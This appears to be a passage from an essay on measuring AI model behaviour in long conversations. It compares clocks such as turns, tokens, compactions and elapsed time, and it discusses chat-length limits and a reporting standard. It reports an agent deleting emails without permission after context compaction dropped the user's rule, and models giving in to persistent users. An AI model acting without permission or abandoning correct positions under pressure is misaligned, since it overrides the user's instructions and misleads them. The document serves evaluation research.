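A curve measured with simulated users may not predict what happens with customers. In *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026), a language model playing someone searching for information wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. How much this difference in message length matters depends on which clock the evaluation uses.

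Suppose a simulated user sends 50 tokens per turn, the model replies with 150, and the model fails at turn 20. If failure depends on the total length of the conversation, the threshold is 4,000 tokens, and a real user who sends about 17 tokens per turn and gets replies of the same length would reach it at turn 24. If failure depends only on the user's text, the threshold is 1,000 tokens, and the real user would reach it at turn 59.

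Making the simulated user write less only partly corrects an evaluation's results. Zerhoudi and colleagues rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a search system served its users in cases where real users found little. The ordinary simulator overestimated this rating by 0.136, and one told to be brief overestimated it by 0.087. A simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages had no detectable bias. Its messages were presumably closer to real ones in what they asked for, as well as in length.

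Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated users with about a thousand real conversations and found that simulations tended to miss the friction real people cause, which could make an evaluation too optimistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) lists several differences between simulated and real users. One is how much information they give per turn, which affects the number of turns a task takes. Another is how they react to errors, for example with accusations, which affects user pressure. Before using a simulated user, an evaluator should compare its message lengths, changes of subject and objections with those in a sample of real conversations.

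### Summaries that reset only some clocks

Many products summarize old messages when the context is nearly full, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent software usually does this at 90 to 95 percent of the context window. For example, a conversation with a model that has a 200,000-token window might reach 180,000 tokens after 40 turns, and the software would then replace the history with a 4,000-token summary.

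| Clock | Just before the summary | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 40 | 40 |
| Total tokens exchanged | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Tokens in context | 180,000 | 4,000 |
| Semantic path length | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Objections | 12 | 12 |

When a summary replaces the earlier conversation, only the number of tokens in the context resets. The count of objections stays at 12, even though the summary may not mention any of them. If the model resists the thirteenth objection as well as it resisted the first, the earlier objections affected it only through their text in the context. If the model gives in, the evaluator should check whether the summary recorded its earlier concessions.

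Compaction may shorten the context, but it doesn't return the model to the start of the conversation, because the summary can leave out the user's rules. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act until the user gave permission. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the 30 sessions to 13.

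In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17 percent of such instructions on average. The main test histories all contained about 100,000 tokens, but ordinary chats averaged 257 user messages, tool-using tasks 9 and research tasks 1. Retention was worst in the chats. This could mean that the number of turns matters, but each chat history combined about 128 separate conversations, so the subject also changed far more often.

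Summarizing a conversation repeatedly loses more information than summarizing it once. Salle and colleagues gave frontier agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. The first summary left out about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores hardly depended on how early the software summarized the history, because the agents could reread their own files. An evaluator who plotted only task scores would conclude that summarization did no harm.

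Evaluators should therefore count compactions as well as turns and tokens. The two GPT models in the study averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run when the software triggered them at 160,000 tokens, but no more than about two at 380,000. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions" can make the model less accurate.

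### Limits in turns, tokens and hours

Companies and lawmakers have to choose a clock when they limit long conversations. On 17 February 2023, Microsoft capped its new Bing chatbot at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. In its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge*, the company defined a turn as a user's question and Bing's reply, and explained that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model". It had found that most users got their answers within five turns. Four days later it raised the limits to 6 and 60, according to Comeau's *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (2023).

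The five-turn limit was easy to understand, and clearing the context after each session removed anything that had built up in it. But five turns can be too many if the user is persistent. In *SPINE*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had collapsed in about half of the conversations about factual errors by the fifth turn.

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, measures the length of a conversation by elapsed time. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must display a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The reminder must suggest a break and state that the chatbot isn't human, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains. After three hours, a child who sends one message a minute will have taken 180 turns, while one who sends a message every ten minutes will have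 taken 18.

The reminder clause in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* uses time as its clock, which is sensible for encouraging a person to rest but poorly suited to preventing the model from degrading. An unsafe reply can come within ten minutes, and the clause doesn't require the operator to clear the context when the reminder appears.

The table compares these limits with some that companies could set on the other clocks.

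| Limit on | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | A long dispute, or errors that build up over many replies | A model that gives in at turn 2, or one enormous message |
| Tokens in context | Pasted documents and long agent runs | Nineteen short objections |
| Semantic path length | A chat that jumps between many subjects | The same objection repeated, or a very gradual change of subject |
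| User pressure | A persistent dispute | A persuasive document that nobody argues for |
| Elapsed time | A child chatting all evening | Fifty quick turns in half an hour |

A limit on pressure could also miss persistent users like those in Salmani and Lewis's experiment if it relied on how harmful each message looked.

### A reporting standard

An evaluator can prevent many of these mistakes by keeping a fuller record and choosing the main clock before seeing the results. A report on behavior in long conversations should include:

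- **The main clock and the definition of failure,** both fixed in advance, with the reason for choosing that clock.
- **All four clocks at every turn.** Besides the quantities needed for curve fitting, the log should record elapsed time, compactions and, for agents, the number of passes. For semantic distance and pressure, it should name the embedding model and the scoring rule.
- **Results on at least two clocks.** One should be a clock that the model can't advance by writing more, such as turns or the user's tokens.
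- **The number of conversations still running at each point,** and why the others ended.
- **The source of the user's messages,** and how their length and content compare with those of real users.
- **The judge's version, its instructions and the text it saw,** with its detection and false-alarm rates on short and long transcripts.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that newer versions of a judge model were not reliably better, so replacing the judge partway through a study could change the scores for reasons unrelated to the model under test. They recommend reporting results for separate parts of the dataset, tests for known biases, and estimates of how often several judges make the same mistakes.
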